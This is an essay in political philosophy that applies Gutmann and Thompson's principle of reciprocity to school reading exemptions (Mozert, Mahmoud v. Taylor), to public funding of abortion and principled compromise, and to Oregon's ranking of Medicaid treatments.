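To answer the appeal to parental liberty, Gutmann and Thompson need to argue that other considerations outweigh it. The natural argument is that a parent's freedom to live by a faith covers the parent's own life, while a child is a separate person and a future citizen who has to learn what other people think. This argument is respectable, but it shows at most that parental liberty is outweighed, not that it is inadmissible as a reason. A citizen who thinks that a different reader does a child no harm could reasonably disagree. On this point the case looks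 more like a deliberative disagreement than segregation did.

### Understanding, assessing and sharing a reason

Much of the dispute over *Mozert* depends on how demanding the reciprocity test is. People often confuse three standards:

- An intelligible reason is one that others can understand as a reason for the person who holds it, given what that person believes.
- An accessible reason is one that others can also assess by their own lights, even if they end up rejecting it.
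- A shared reason is one that others already accept as a reason.

Gutmann and Thompson's wording supports more than one reading. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* they ask for reasons that are "comprehensible" to the people they bind, which sounds like a requirement that reasons be intelligible. Frost's reason met that requirement, since anyone can see why a mother who treats the Bible as the final authority would keep her daughter away from a book that she thinks contradicts it. But in the same passage they rule out an appeal to revelation alone, whether divine or secular, and the intelligibility requirement cannot explain why.

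Gutmann and Thompson's phrase "mutually acceptable" suggests that reasons must rest on shared premises, and Pamental reads them this way when he writes that a citizen may not rest a claim on premises the other side rejects. This standard is too strict, because anyone could defeat an argument by rejecting its premises. It would also rule out both sides' positions on abortion, which Gutmann and Thompson think satisfy reciprocity.

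Gutmann and Thompson need accessibility as their standard, and what they write about experts supports this reading. Few citizens can check an engineer's calculations, but the two still allow people to rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms others can follow, provided there are independent grounds for trust, such as a record of reliable judgements or other experts with a reason to scrutinise them. Someone who knows no engineering can still find out whether the engineer's earlier bridges stood up. A believer might answer that Scripture has earned her trust in much the same way, but an outsider has no comparable way to check whether the Bible is right about telepathy.

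The verdict on each side's reason changes with the standard:

| Reason | Intelligible? | Accessible? | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bible forbids these books | Yes | No | No |
| Parents should direct their children's religious upbringing | Yes | Yes | In general, but not as applied to these lessons |
| Future citizens need practice in judging unfamiliar views | Yes | Yes | In general, but not where the parents think the Bible gives the answer |

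If reasons need only be intelligible, the test excludes almost nothing that anyone sincerely believes. If they must be shared, neither side can meet the test where they disagree. The parents accepted that critical reading is an essential skill, but Frost did not want her children making critical judgements on matters she believed the Bible settled, so the board could not have justified its rule to her. Requiring reasons to be accessible gives Gutmann and Thompson the result they want, but only against the appeal to revelation.

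### An unequal burden

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher who taught at Yale, thinks a standard of this kind treats believers unfairly. In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with the philosopher Robert Audi, he points out that many religious people believe their religion requires them to base their decisions about justice on it. If their fellow citizens tell them to find some other basis for political argument, they have to separate their political lives from their religious ones, and citizens without a religion rarely face the same demand.

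The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg makes a related objection to the schooling itself. In a 1993 article on *Mozert*, she argues that the parents saw, and the court missed, that a school already treats faith as a matter of personal opinion when it presents a faith as one view among many for pupils to consider. If parents hold their faith as the truth, neutral exposure can assimilate their children into a different outlook.

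Lively had tried to meet this worry by separating civil from religious tolerance. On his view, a school may teach pupils to live and let live, but not that all religions are equally true. Boggs accepted the distinction and noted that the parents did not object to civil tolerance. He thought it harder to say whether the series taught religious tolerance indirectly, by leaving out the parents' own religion. By the parents' count, 47 stories referred to or grew out of religions; three of these stories were Christian and none was Protestant. This complaint is accessible, because anyone can count the stories. Lively answered that a balance that satisfied one faith would slight another. That is true, but it does little to justify leaving out the religion of most of the county.

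Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton, defends the school in "Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism" (1995). He grants that the reading programme weighs more heavily on fundamentalists than on other families, but denies that this makes it unfair. A liberal democracy depends on its citizens having habits such as toleration, he argues, and no way of teaching those habits will affect every creed equally. The state should not tell pupils that their religion is false, or take a position on how they should think about religious truth. He thinks a school that keeps to this limit owes the parents no exemption, because an exemption would let them veto a reasonable civic education.

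This is a good reply to anyone who demands equal effects, since no law could meet that demand. It is weaker against Stolzenberg, who doubts that a school can teach the civic habits without changing how children hold their faith. Macedo accepts that the lessons might have this effect and thinks the public may require them anyway. In that case the parents' loss is real, and calling the lessons neutral does not reduce it.

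Gutmann and Thompson can add that their requirement applies to secular authorities too. Someone who follows a political prophet but will not explain why the prophet is right also fails to meet it. A religious citizen may keep her religious reason as long as she also offers one that people outside her faith can assess. Frost could have met the requirement by appealing to parental liberty. But this does not help the believer Wolterstorff has in mind, who thinks it wrong to argue on any but religious grounds.

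### Different reasons for the same law

Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier reject the accessibility requirement. In "The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity" (2009), they hold that a coercive law is justified when each person subject to it has sufficient reason of his own to accept it. Those reasons need only be intelligible, and people can support the same law for different reasons without translating them for one another. A Baptist may support religious freedom because he believes God wants worship to be free, and an atheist because he wants the churches to leave him alone.

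The same rule lets an intelligible objection defeat a law, so religious reasons can block coercion far more easily than they can support it. A ban on telepathy stories in every classroom would fail because secular parents have no reason to accept it, and a rule that Frost's daughter must read them would fail because Frost has no sufficient reason to accept that. The convergence view thus shifts the burden of proof to the board, which is doing the coercing and has to justify the rule to Frost in terms of what she believes.

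If Frost's objection counts because it follows from her beliefs, her neighbours can check whether she is sincere and consistent, but they have no standing to ask whether the beliefs are right. Citizens then largely lose the means of examining one another's reasons. Gutmann and Thompson rely on that kind of questioning to correct mistakes.

The view may also exempt too many objectors. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), which Judge Cornelia Kennedy cited against the parents, the Supreme Court held that the Amish had to pay Social Security taxes despite their religious objection, because the system could not accommodate every such belief. Gaus and Vallier can reply that an objection defeats a law only if the objector would prefer, by her own standards, to have no law on the matter, so if she would rather pay a tax she dislikes than live without public order, her objection does not defeat the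 tax.

In *Mozert*, however, the result depends on what counts as the law. If it is the compulsory reading lesson, Frost would prefer not to have it. If it is the whole system of free public schools, some parents might accept the Holt readers in order to keep it. One child did go back to class, because his family could not afford any other schooling.

### Whether an exemption needs justifying

A simpler objection is that the parents demanded nothing of anyone. Citizens owe one another reasons when they bind one another, and the other pupils would have gone on reading the Holt books. If the exemption imposes nothing on others, the argument from reciprocity does not apply to it.

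Kennedy's concurring opinion lists the problems an exemption might cause. In grades one to four, teachers used the readers throughout the day, and in every grade they brought ideas from the readers into other subjects. With an exemption, each teacher would have had to learn what the parents objected to, then either avoid those subjects or send the children out whenever they came up. Pupils who left a core subject every day because of their religion would remind everyone else of the religious division, and families of other faiths could ask for the same treatment. Kennedy concluded that these problems justified refusing the exemption even if the lessons did burden the parents' religion.

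Boggs found no evidence of bad effects from the period when the schools were still excusing children, and reasoned that the board would surely have produced any that existed. He added that the board could not serve its interest in educating these children if it drove them out of its schools. He thought the burden on the parents was real, and voted for the board only because he did not believe that Supreme Court precedent allowed judges to supervise a curriculum in this way.

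The evidence in this exchange favored Boggs. The board could still appeal to the children's own education, but its reading expert testified that critical reading is very difficult to measure, so he could not say whether children with good grades lacked this skill. That is awkward for Gutmann and Thompson, because the board's reason was supposed to be the one that other citizens could assess.

The parents still owed some justification. Hull's order required the schools to find space for the children during reading lessons, and an exemption decides something for children who are too young to decide it themselves. But a small imposition needs only a modest reason, and parental liberty seems to be enough to justify letting seventeen children work from an older textbook in the library.

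### *Mahmoud v. Taylor*

Montgomery County, Maryland, is a much larger test of the problems that Kennedy predicted. Its school district had more than 160,000 pupils in 2022–23, when the board introduced a set of storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children in kindergarten to fifth grade. In one, a prince marries a knight. In another, a child called Penelope tells his mother that he is a boy. Schools at first notified parents and excused children whose families objected, but the board ended this policy in March 2023. One official said that schools could not handle the growing number of requests without significant disruption, and that children who saw classmates leave would face stigma and isolation. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

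In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the parents. Its order applies only while the lawsuit continues, and requires the board to tell the parents in advance when teachers will use the books and to let them withdraw their children from those lessons. But the Court's reasoning applies to public schools everywhere. Walsh (2025), in *Supreme Court Sides With Parents in LGBTQ+ Curriculum Opt-Out Case*, called the decision significant for schools across the nation.

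Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion removes the main legal grounds for Lively's opinion. Lively had confined *Yoder* to the unusual circumstances of the Amish, while Alito treats it as a general principle. A school burdens religious exercise if its instruction poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs that parents want to pass on, even if the lesson could be described as mere exposure. Judges are to consider the particular beliefs, the age of the children, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or with pressure to conform. Lively had also pointed to church schools and home teaching, but the majority answered that a state may not make free schooling conditional on accepting such a burden. A school that imposes one must now show that its policy is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order.

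Frost might still lose under this test. The Holt readers contained a wide range of views, whereas the majority thought the Maryland storybooks presented some values as things to celebrate and others as things to reject. The Maryland board had also suggested that if a child said a character born a girl could not be a boy, the teacher could reply that the comment was hurtful. Lively had written that disciplining a pupil for disputing the material might violate free exercise, so the Maryland parents had a stronger case than Frost even by his reasoning. They also had a better accessible reason, since a nonreligious parent could object to a teacher rebuking a six-year-old for repeating what she learned at home.

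The ruling leaves the moral argument about reciprocity largely unresolved. The justices had to decide only whether the lessons threatened the parents' sincere beliefs about sex and marriage, not whether those beliefs were reasonable. That is probably a sensible rule for judges, who are badly placed to assess theology. But a parent with a sincere religious objection to interracial marriage could say that a story about a happy interracial wedding undermines what he teaches at home. If the stories are alike in tone and the children are the same age, his religious burden looks much the same as that of the other parents. Any difference between the cases has to come from the state's reason for refusing him, and the sincerity of his belief does not help to assess that reason.

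One member of the Maryland board compared the objecting parents to white supremacists who want to keep their children from learning about civil rights. She also wondered whether a pupil who had asked for an exemption was "parroting dogma". Gutmann and Thompson presume that critics should answer a position on its merits, so the comparison would need an argument to support it. Defenders of segregation appealed to beliefs that denied other people equal standing. The two sides disagree about whether the Maryland parents' beliefs do the same.

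The majority discounted the board's concern for an undisrupted classroom because the board still let children opt out of other activities, including sex education. The criticism of the board's consistency is fair, but it does not show that the concern was unfounded. A child with two fathers has an interest in not watching classmates leave the room when the teacher opens a book about a family like his. His parents can explain that interest to anyone, just as the parents who want their children to leave can explain parental liberty. Both reasons therefore satisfy reciprocity, but satisfying it does not give either reason priority over the other.

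## Abortion and its public funding: keeping disagreement small

In the Maryland storybook dispute, two reasons both satisfied reciprocity but supported opposite policies. Legislatures face the same problem over abortion. Gutmann and Thompson count it as a deliberative disagreement because each side argues from a principle the other also accepts. Opponents of abortion appeal to the protection of innocent life, and supporters of abortion rights appeal to a woman's liberty to decide what happens to her body. They disagree mainly about whether a fetus is a person. Embryology can describe how a fetus develops but cannot settle what people owe it at each stage, and neither side's answer is radically implausible.

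If this is right, a legislature may permit abortion or restrict it, but no legislature could justify segregated railway cars. That leaves open how the winners and losers should treat each other.

### The principles of accommodation

Gutmann and Thompson answer with the principles of accommodation from their 1990 article, which they kept in *Democracy and Disagreement*. The principles express mutual respect, which requires citizens to take a favorable attitude towards the people they disagree with and engage with their arguments, rather than merely leave them alone. *The Sense of Reciprocity* (2010) describes the task as affirming the moral status of one's own view, which Gutmann and Thompson call civic integrity, while acknowledging the moral standing of the opponent's, which they call civic magnanimity.

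Civic integrity consists of three kinds of consistency. Consistency in speech means stating a moral position because one holds it, whoever is listening. A candidate who opposes abortion in one county and avoids the subject in the next gives his opponents no position to engage with. He may change his mind, as long as he can explain why. Speech also has to be consistent with action, so an official who campaigned against abortion as the killing of children should not lose interest once in office. Finally, citizens should accept what their principles imply on other questions. Someone who opposes abortion out of respect for life should care whether poor children get enough to eat, and someone who supports abortion rights so that women can control their lives should care whether poor women have that control.

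This last requirement is easy to misuse. If an opponent of abortion believes that the state has a stricter duty to prevent killing than to relieve poverty, she can vote against a welfare bill without being a hypocrite. But she owes her opponents an explanation of why the two duties differ.

Civic magnanimity also has three parts. First, citizens should acknowledge in speech that the opposing position is a moral one. Supporters of abortion rights should not accuse every opponent of wanting to control women, and opponents should not call every woman who has an abortion selfish. Second, citizens should keep an open mind, so that a good argument could still change their view and their vote. Third, they should justify their position in the way that rejects as little as possible of what reasonable opponents hold, a practice called the economy of moral disagreement.

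### Changing the reason or changing the law

In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, Thompson and Gutmann define the economy of moral disagreement as a rule about rationales. Citizens who justify a policy on moral grounds should look for the rationale that rejects as little as possible of the position they oppose, but they need not change the policy itself.

Suppose two citizens support a law that permits abortion in the first six months. One argues that a fetus matters no more than an appendix. The other relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). Thomson imagines a woman who wakes to find that strangers have connected a sick violinist to her kidneys, and that he will die unless she stays in bed with him for nine months. The violinist is plainly a person, but Thomson thinks the woman may disconnect herself. A citizen who argues this way can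 defend the law without denying that a fetus is a person. An opponent of abortion can also narrow the disagreement, by basing a ban on the fetus's claim to life without suggesting that pregnancy is a fair penalty for sex.

However, citizens cannot swap one rationale for another quite so freely, because the rationale affects how far a law extends. Thomson's argument supports ending a pregnancy but not killing a fetus that could survive outside the womb. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) based the right to abortion on privacy, which the Supreme Court came to treat as a freedom from interference. This allowed the Court to hold in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) that the government need not pay for a poor woman's abortion, since it had not caused her poverty. An argument from equality would have made that conclusion harder to reach.

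Gutmann and Thompson also want some changes of policy. *Democracy and Disagreement* recommends that supporters of abortion rights "move a small but significant way" towards their opponents' concerns, and allows that moral compromise may sometimes be required. They do not ask anyone to give up a conviction just to reach agreement. Their examples of economizing on moral disagreement include the British committee under Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended that scientists stop research on a human embryo at fourteen days. This policy satisfied neither the people who wanted no research nor those who wanted no limit.

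May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, distinguishes moral compromise from correction. A person makes a moral compromise when she accepts a policy she considers worse on its merits because other people disagree with her. If their arguments convince her that her original policy was mistaken, she has corrected it. Her reason for compromising is pragmatic if the disagreement matters only because it threatens her other goals. It is principled if reasonable disagreement counts in itself, even for a party with the votes to get its way. May, a philosopher, argues that there are no principled reasons to compromise on abortion, and probably none to compromise on anything else in politics.

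He also observes that few writers who recommend a compromise on abortion say what it would be. Stephen Macedo briefly suggests legal abortion up to a certain point, with compulsory consultations. The political theorist Colin Bird suggests a limit at viability, when a fetus can survive outside the womb. The philosopher Martin Benjamin would limit the right to the first trimester, but concedes that many religious opponents might never accept any such proposal in good conscience. There may be no possible compromise on the main question, which is whether a woman has a right to end an early pregnancy simply because she does not want it. Public funding is a better test of the theory because the proposals are definite.

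### Who should pay

May imagines a politician called Jane, whose party has a comfortable majority. Jane supports a legally enforceable right to abortion in the first two trimesters and opposes waiting periods and compulsory consultations. She wants the state to take no view on whether abortion is ethical, and to fund abortions from ordinary taxes, as it does comparable health care. Her opponents do not want to pay for what they regard as killing.

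The philosopher George Sher proposed in 1981 that abortion remain legal but receive no public money. This resembles the Hyde Amendment, which since 1977 has barred federal money for most abortions under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Sher argued that funding makes conservatives actively support abortions they would otherwise only tolerate, and that since either side might be wrong, respect for opponents can justify a concession. Instead of funding abortions, he would support struggling mothers financially and provide an effective adoption programme.

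May replies that every public programme makes someone support what he opposes. A pacifist's arguments are about as reasonable as an abortion opponent's, yet nobody thinks the state should cut its defence budget to accommodate him. Funding abortion also does not commit the state to approving of it. Jane wants poor women to be able to choose either way, and she can want this while believing that some of their choices are wrong.

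Gutmann and Thompson also reject Sher's proposal. Quoting Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Harris v. McRae*, they argue that a government that pays for childbirth but not for abortion makes poor women an offer they cannot afford to refuse. They still look for a way to spare opponents of abortion from paying for it. May distinguishes three schemes in their discussion.

| Scheme | How it works | Gutmann and Thompson's view | May's objection |
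|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Objectors pay less tax, in proportion to what the state spends on abortion | They reject it because other taxpayers would bear an unequal compulsory burden | A sincere belief that abortion is wrong does not entitle anyone to pay less |
| Voluntary gifts | Supporters donate money on top of the tax they owe | They do not clearly separate it from earmarking, and one of their examples works this way | One group would pay for something that justice requires of everyone |
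| Earmarking | Supporters direct part of the tax they already owe to abortion | They seem to favor it | Objectors' taxes replace the money elsewhere, so they still subsidise abortion |

Gutmann and Thompson's two examples are boxes on tax forms. Colorado's boxes let taxpayers donate part of a refund. The federal form's box for the Presidential Campaign Fund earmarks money without raising anyone's tax.

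Suppose supporters and opponents of abortion each owe $500 in tax, and the state spends $10 of the $1,000 on abortions. With an exemption, opponents pay $495, and supporters must pay $505 if the state is to keep all its services. With voluntary gifts, each group pays $495 in tax and supporters add $10, so the totals are the same, but the $10 is neither compelled nor guaranteed. With earmarking, each group still pays $500 and the state buys the same things as it would without the scheme. Supporters' money covers the $10 for abortions and $490 of the other spending, and opponents' money covers the remaining $500.

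May therefore calls earmarking cosmetic. He is right as long as supporters earmark enough. If they earmark only $6, either the state breaks its promise to opponents or some poor women go without. Earmarking thus either changes nothing or is unfair to poor women. Gutmann and Thompson could answer that an opponent may care which account her money goes into, much as a pacifist might prefer to pay for hospitals. This preference is real and easy for a state to satisfy, but satisfying it is a modest result for a scheme meant to reduce her complicity in what she considers murder.

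May's own treatment of complicity is harsher. He thinks that helping with an activity is a moral problem only if the activity is wrong, and that believing it wrong does not entitle anyone to special treatment. In his view, a conscript who refused to serve in the army of apartheid South Africa was justified because apartheid was unjust, not because he sincerely thought so. This reasoning seems inadequate for a state that claims to take no view on the ethics of abortion, because such a state cannot tell the objector that she is mistaken. But it can refuse her the exemption on the simpler ground the Supreme Court gave in *United States v. Lee*, the Amish tax case, that no tax system can accommodate every such objection.

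### When there is no public money

May has an argument for funding that does not depend on its effect on opponents. He adopts, loosely, Rawls's difference principle, according to which social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. He then gives evidence that withholding funds harms these people:

- A 1999 study of North Carolina, which funded abortions intermittently, found that when no money was available, 37 percent of the women who would otherwise have had an abortion carried the pregnancy to term.
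- In a 1983 report by the Alan Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 60 percent of Medicaid recipients described serious hardship in paying for an abortion, compared with 27 percent of other women. Some had used money for rent or food, and some had turned to prostitution.
- Women eligible for Medicaid waited two to three weeks longer than others because of the difficulty of finding the money. Delay raises the price. In 2001 the average charge at an abortion clinic was $364 at ten weeks, $720 at sixteen and $1,290 at twenty.
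- In 2000, 34 percent of American women lived in a county without an abortion provider. In 2001, 24 percent of women who had an abortion outside a hospital travelled more than fifty miles for it.

Much of this evidence was already old when May published it, and funding alone would not solve the problem of distance. The North Carolina result is the most informative because researchers could compare women's decisions with and without funding. It shows that many poor women's decisions depended on the subsidy. An opponent of abortion can accept the figure and draw the opposite conclusion, since to her the 37 percent are children who were born because the state did not pay.

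The figures do count against Sher, who thought that the case for funding rested mainly on its utility and that respect for opponents could outweigh that case. If withholding funds makes the poorest women markedly worse off, then funding is a matter of justice on any egalitarian view, and an egalitarian will not give it up for good relations with conservatives. Sher offers support for mothers in exchange, but that does not give a woman what she needs if she does not want to be pregnant.

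Gutmann and Thompson run into difficulty because they rely on liberty, where May relies on equality. They say that paying for childbirth but not abortion puts almost irresistible pressure on a poor woman. May answers that a strong incentive does not usually violate anyone's liberty. A government that gave large tax breaks to small families would not infringe the rights of people who wanted many children. The pressure on the poor woman is wrong only if she was already entitled to a funded abortion, which Sher denies.

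Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, had noticed the same problem in "Internal Disagreements" (1999). Sincere people who want fair terms can disagree about a right to funded abortion, just as they disagree about abortion itself, so it is strange that Gutmann and Thompson try to minimise their other disagreements with opponents of abortion but treat this right as fixed. By their own theory, a legislature that refuses to fund abortion acts on a position that nobody has shown to be unreasonable. They can still argue that the legislature made the wrong choice, but they cannot easily explain why supporters should accommodate their opponents on other questions and not on this one.

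### May's four targets

Jane has the votes to pass her policy. May considers four arguments that she should moderate it anyway.

The first reason for compromise is that abortion is complex and she might be wrong. May agrees that she might, but a policy halfway between hers and her opponents' might be wrong too. Doubt gives her a reason to listen and reconsider, but not to think the middle policy is safer. One policy might do less damage if she is mistaken, but that is one of its merits, and she should already have taken it into account. This seems correct, and it answers many careless arguments for moderation.

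The second argument is that compromise shows respect. May uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect. Recognition respect is what we owe every person as a person. A policy that denies it is unjust, so Jane should correct the policy rather than compromise on it. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's qualities, such as an opponent's moral seriousness. Jane may well owe her opponents this too, but she can show it by answering their arguments carefully, avoiding insults and working with them on other matters. Her esteem for them is not by itself a reason to enact part of what they want.

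The third argument is that a democratic government should accommodate all its citizens. May replies that the government should include them in making decisions, but that each decision need not reflect part of everyone's views. If Jane's party won an election on a manifesto that included her abortion policy, it may carry out the whole policy.

The last argument May rejects appeals to reciprocity. If terms of cooperation should be acceptable to everyone, then perhaps Jane should give up a policy her opponents can't accept and look for one that both sides can. May answers that fairness can mean mutual benefit, as in Rawls's earlier theory, and that Jane's policy might be the fairest in that sense even though some reasonable people reject it. Rawls later required terms that others could reasonably accept, but Jane meets that requirement too, because she can defend her policy by appealing to political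 values such as equality, without asking anyone to give up a religion or a philosophy.

May's last reply affects Gutmann and Thompson less than it appears to. Their principle of reciprocity governs the reasons people give, and they already accept that a government may act on either position in a deliberative disagreement, so Jane does not violate reciprocity by passing her policy unchanged. But May does undermine their further claim that the principles of accommodation may sometimes require a compromise. To defend that claim, they need some value besides reciprocity, and he has given fairly good reasons for doubting that respect or inclusion is enough.

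### Defenders of principled compromise

Daniel Weinstock, a philosopher at McGill University, replied to May in "On the Possibility of Principled Moral Compromise" (2013). He gives three reasons to compromise that do not depend on a threat to anyone's goals. Compromise shows respect for people we have reason to regard as our equals in judgement about public questions. It makes up for the gap between democratic institutions and democratic ideals. It also expresses a desirable kind of community among citizens.

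May had already answered much of the first reason. The second is more effective because it challenges one of his assumptions. Jane's opponents can accept defeat as fair only if the election gave them a fair chance, and badly drawn districts and unequal access to money are among the ways real elections fall short of this. People also vote for a whole manifesto, so a party can win while most of its own voters oppose one item in it. A majority that knows this has some reason not to behave as if it had won a referendum on abortion funding. May could reply that this reason comes from the defects of the election rather than from the disagreement. Perhaps so, but it would apply to every majority that has ever governed, even where the minority could not retaliate.

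Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, challenges May's framing of the problem. He agrees that if one policy is best all things considered, nobody can have an all-things-considered reason to prefer another, but he argues that the disagreement may itself help determine which policy is best. Following Fabian Wendt, he distinguishes the policy that would be ideally best, leaving aside how people receive it, from the policy that is best all things considered. Jane might think that tax funding would be ideal if everyone accepted it and still judge that a more limited scheme is better in a divided country.

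Kappel also separates reasons for a compromise from reasons for compromising. A reason for a compromise supports a particular policy because of where it lies between the competing positions, for example because it divides benefits evenly between two groups that each wanted all of them. A reason for compromising supports the process of making concessions and may come from inclusion, reciprocity or civic friendship, but it need not favor any specific result. This helps to explain why so many writers recommend a compromise on abortion without being able to describe one.

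The argument shows, contrary to May, that principled compromise is coherent, but not that these reasons are weighty enough to change what Jane should do about funding. The reasons also need a limit, because otherwise white resentment would have counted as a reason to go slowly on desegregation. Gutmann and Thompson's distinction between deliberative and nondeliberative disagreement can supply one. On their account, citizens should accommodate their opponents' reasonable views, and the defence of segregation was not reasonable.

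Schweitzer (2014), in *Principled Compromise in Theorizing about Justice*, offers a different defence, which starts from the constitution. She argues that citizens of a pluralist democracy share a common project and should want one another to accept its basic terms for moral reasons. Her main example is the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. The feminist writer Betty Friedan urged feminists and antifeminists to modify their ideas of justice and give up the wish to impose their views. The amendment failed anyway in 1982. Schweitzer's argument seems more persuasive for a constitution, which people live under for generations and can rarely change, than for a budget that the next legislature may rewrite.

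Some compromises are worse than either side's proposal. Ronald Dworkin imagined a law that permitted abortion only to women born in certain years, so that each side would get its way in proportion to its numbers. Almost everyone would reject it, because it treats two women differently for no reason that either could accept. Besson develops this point in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* and concludes that combining rival conceptions of the same principle of justice is at most second best. Keeping abortion legal but unfunded is less arbitrary than Dworkin's law, since opponents' wish not to pay is a reason of sorts, but in practice it makes the right depend on income.

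Gutmann and Thompson returned to the subject in *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012). They define compromise much as May does, as an agreement in which each side gives up something it values, and they worry that permanent campaigning has made politicians unwilling to compromise when they govern. Campaigners stand firm on principle and distrust their opponents, while legislators have to adapt their principles and trust their opponents somewhat. Their chief argument is that refusing every compromise preserves the status quo, which both sides may think worse than the deal they could have made. May does not dispute this, because it is a pragmatic reason to compromise. The book explains well why a party without full control should bargain in good faith, but it gives less reason for concessions by a party like Jane's.

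### After *Dobbs*

May wrote when *Roe* still guaranteed the basic right to abortion, so philosophers argued largely about its limits. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and returned the question to legislatures and voters. Chief Justice John Roberts alone would have upheld Mississippi's fifteen-week limit without deciding whether to abandon the right altogether. His stated reason was that judges should decide no more than a case requires. In May's terms, this is a reason on the merits, about the proper role of a court, even though the result looks like splitting the difference.

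At the end of 2025, thirteen states banned abortion at every stage of pregnancy, with limited exceptions, and four more banned it from about the sixth week. The Hyde Amendment, which Congress renews in its spending laws, limits federal Medicaid funding for abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About twenty states use their own money to pay for other abortions. May counted seventeen such states in May 2005, thirteen of them under court order. Colorado began paying in January 2026, after its voters repealed a constitutional ban on such spending.

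Federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, that Medicaid patients cannot sue a state for excluding the provider they chose. In July Congress barred federal Medicaid payments to Planned Parenthood and a few other abortion providers for one year, including payments for contraception and cancer screening. Supporters of the bar argue that money for screening frees other money for abortions. May likewise says that earmarking leaves opponents subsidising abortion indirectly. If this is right, no way of separating accounts will satisfy a consistent objector.

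Congress nevertheless tried separate accounts in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. An insurer that covers abortion in a subsidised plan must collect at least one dollar a month from each customer for that purpose and keep the money apart from federal funds. Maryland's insurers collected far more than they paid out, and in 2025 the state decided to spend part of the surplus on abortions for people who could not afford them. The arrangement resembles earmarking, except that customers pay because of the plan they bought, whatever they think of abortion. An objector can avoid the charge only if an insurer offers her a plan that doesn't cover abortion.

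The bans also reverse the position of May's politician. In the thirteen states, the party with the votes opposes abortion, and the same argument gives it no principled reason to make concessions either. May accepts that opponents of abortion, if they were right, would have no principled reason to permit elective abortions. If they are wrong, their mistake is the position itself, not their refusal to soften it. A woman in Texas who wants an abortion can therefore tell her legislators that they are mistaken, but not that they owe her side legal concessions. May already saw in 2005 that American progressives had a practical interest in praising principled compromise because their opponents held power, but he thought it would be awkward to recommend a principle for that reason.

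### The economy as a rule about reasons

The narrower rule, that citizens should choose the rationale that rejects least of what their opponents believe, can stand even if May is right about policies. Jane can defend the same law with a less hostile argument without giving up anything on the merits, so doing so is not a compromise in May's sense. She already follows the rule by defending funding as a way of letting poor women choose, rather than claiming that an abortion should trouble a woman no more than an appendectomy. May also wants her government to avoid ridiculing its opponents' arguments, and asks Jane to criticise those arguments without insulting the people who make them.

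The rule needs a limit. Civic integrity requires people to mean what they say, so a citizen who finds Thomson's violinist argument unconvincing should not use it merely because it offends fewer people. She should choose a less offensive reason only if she believes it and it supports the law about as well as her other reasons. Some citizens will not have this choice. For example, a person who opposes abortion solely because she believes a fetus has a right to life cannot justify a ban without rejecting her opponents' main claim.

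An opponent might also object that a courteous rationale requires nothing of the majority and leaves her with the same law. This is often true, but giving a rationale commits the majority to what it implies. If a state funds abortion so that poor women can make their own choice, then by the third requirement of civic integrity it should also help the woman who wants to have the child and cannot afford to. Many opponents of abortion want that help for her too. Jane can vote for such help without conceding anything, because it follows from her own principle.

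The same holds for a state that bans abortion to protect life. Mississippi, whose law led to *Dobbs*, used to end Medicaid coverage for many new mothers two months after the birth. In 2023 it extended the coverage to a year. Governor Tate Reeves, who had been reluctant, said the state had to do more for mothers now that *Roe* was gone. Supporters of abortion rights had wanted the same extension for their own reasons.

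## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments: deciding in rounds

Mississippi's extension of Medicaid for new mothers cost money that the state could have spent on other patients. Oregon made this kind of choice openly in the early 1990s, when a commission ranked hundreds of medical treatments by importance so that legislators could decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay. Gutmann and Thompson use the case to show what deliberation adds to an aggregative conception of democracy, which combines people's preferences without requiring them to give reasons.

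Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, traces the plan to the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. He needed a bone marrow transplant in 1987, the year the legislature ended Medicaid coverage of transplants. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, reasoned that a legislature can save money on Medicaid by removing people, paying doctors less or covering fewer treatments. He thought covering fewer treatments did the least harm, provided the state dropped the least effective ones first.

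His 1989 law opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty level and set up the commission. The legislature would draw a line across the finished list, and Medicaid would not pay for anything below it. Legislators could neither change the order nor save money by cutting doctors' pay.

### A tooth and an appendix

The commission had eleven unpaid members: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers of health care. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes how they went about the work. They ranked pairs, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix, because a treatment has no value apart from a condition. Doctors estimated how likely each outcome was five years later, with and without treatment. A telephone survey asked 1,001 Oregonians to score symptoms and impairments from 0, for death, to 100,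 for perfect health. The commission then calculated

net benefit = Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ qᵢvᵢ

where v is the public's score for an outcome, p is its probability with treatment and q its probability without.

Cost also factored into the first ranking. Hadorn writes in *Oregon priority setting process* that, in standard theory, ranking services by cost divided by expected health benefit gives the most health for a fixed budget.

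In an invented example, 99 percent of patients who have an appendectomy recover fully and the rest die, while half of untreated patients die. The net benefit is 99 − 50, or 49 points. If the operation costs $4,900, each point costs $100. A tooth cap that costs $80 and adds one point gives more benefit per dollar. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap sixty-one teeth and gain 61 points instead of 49.

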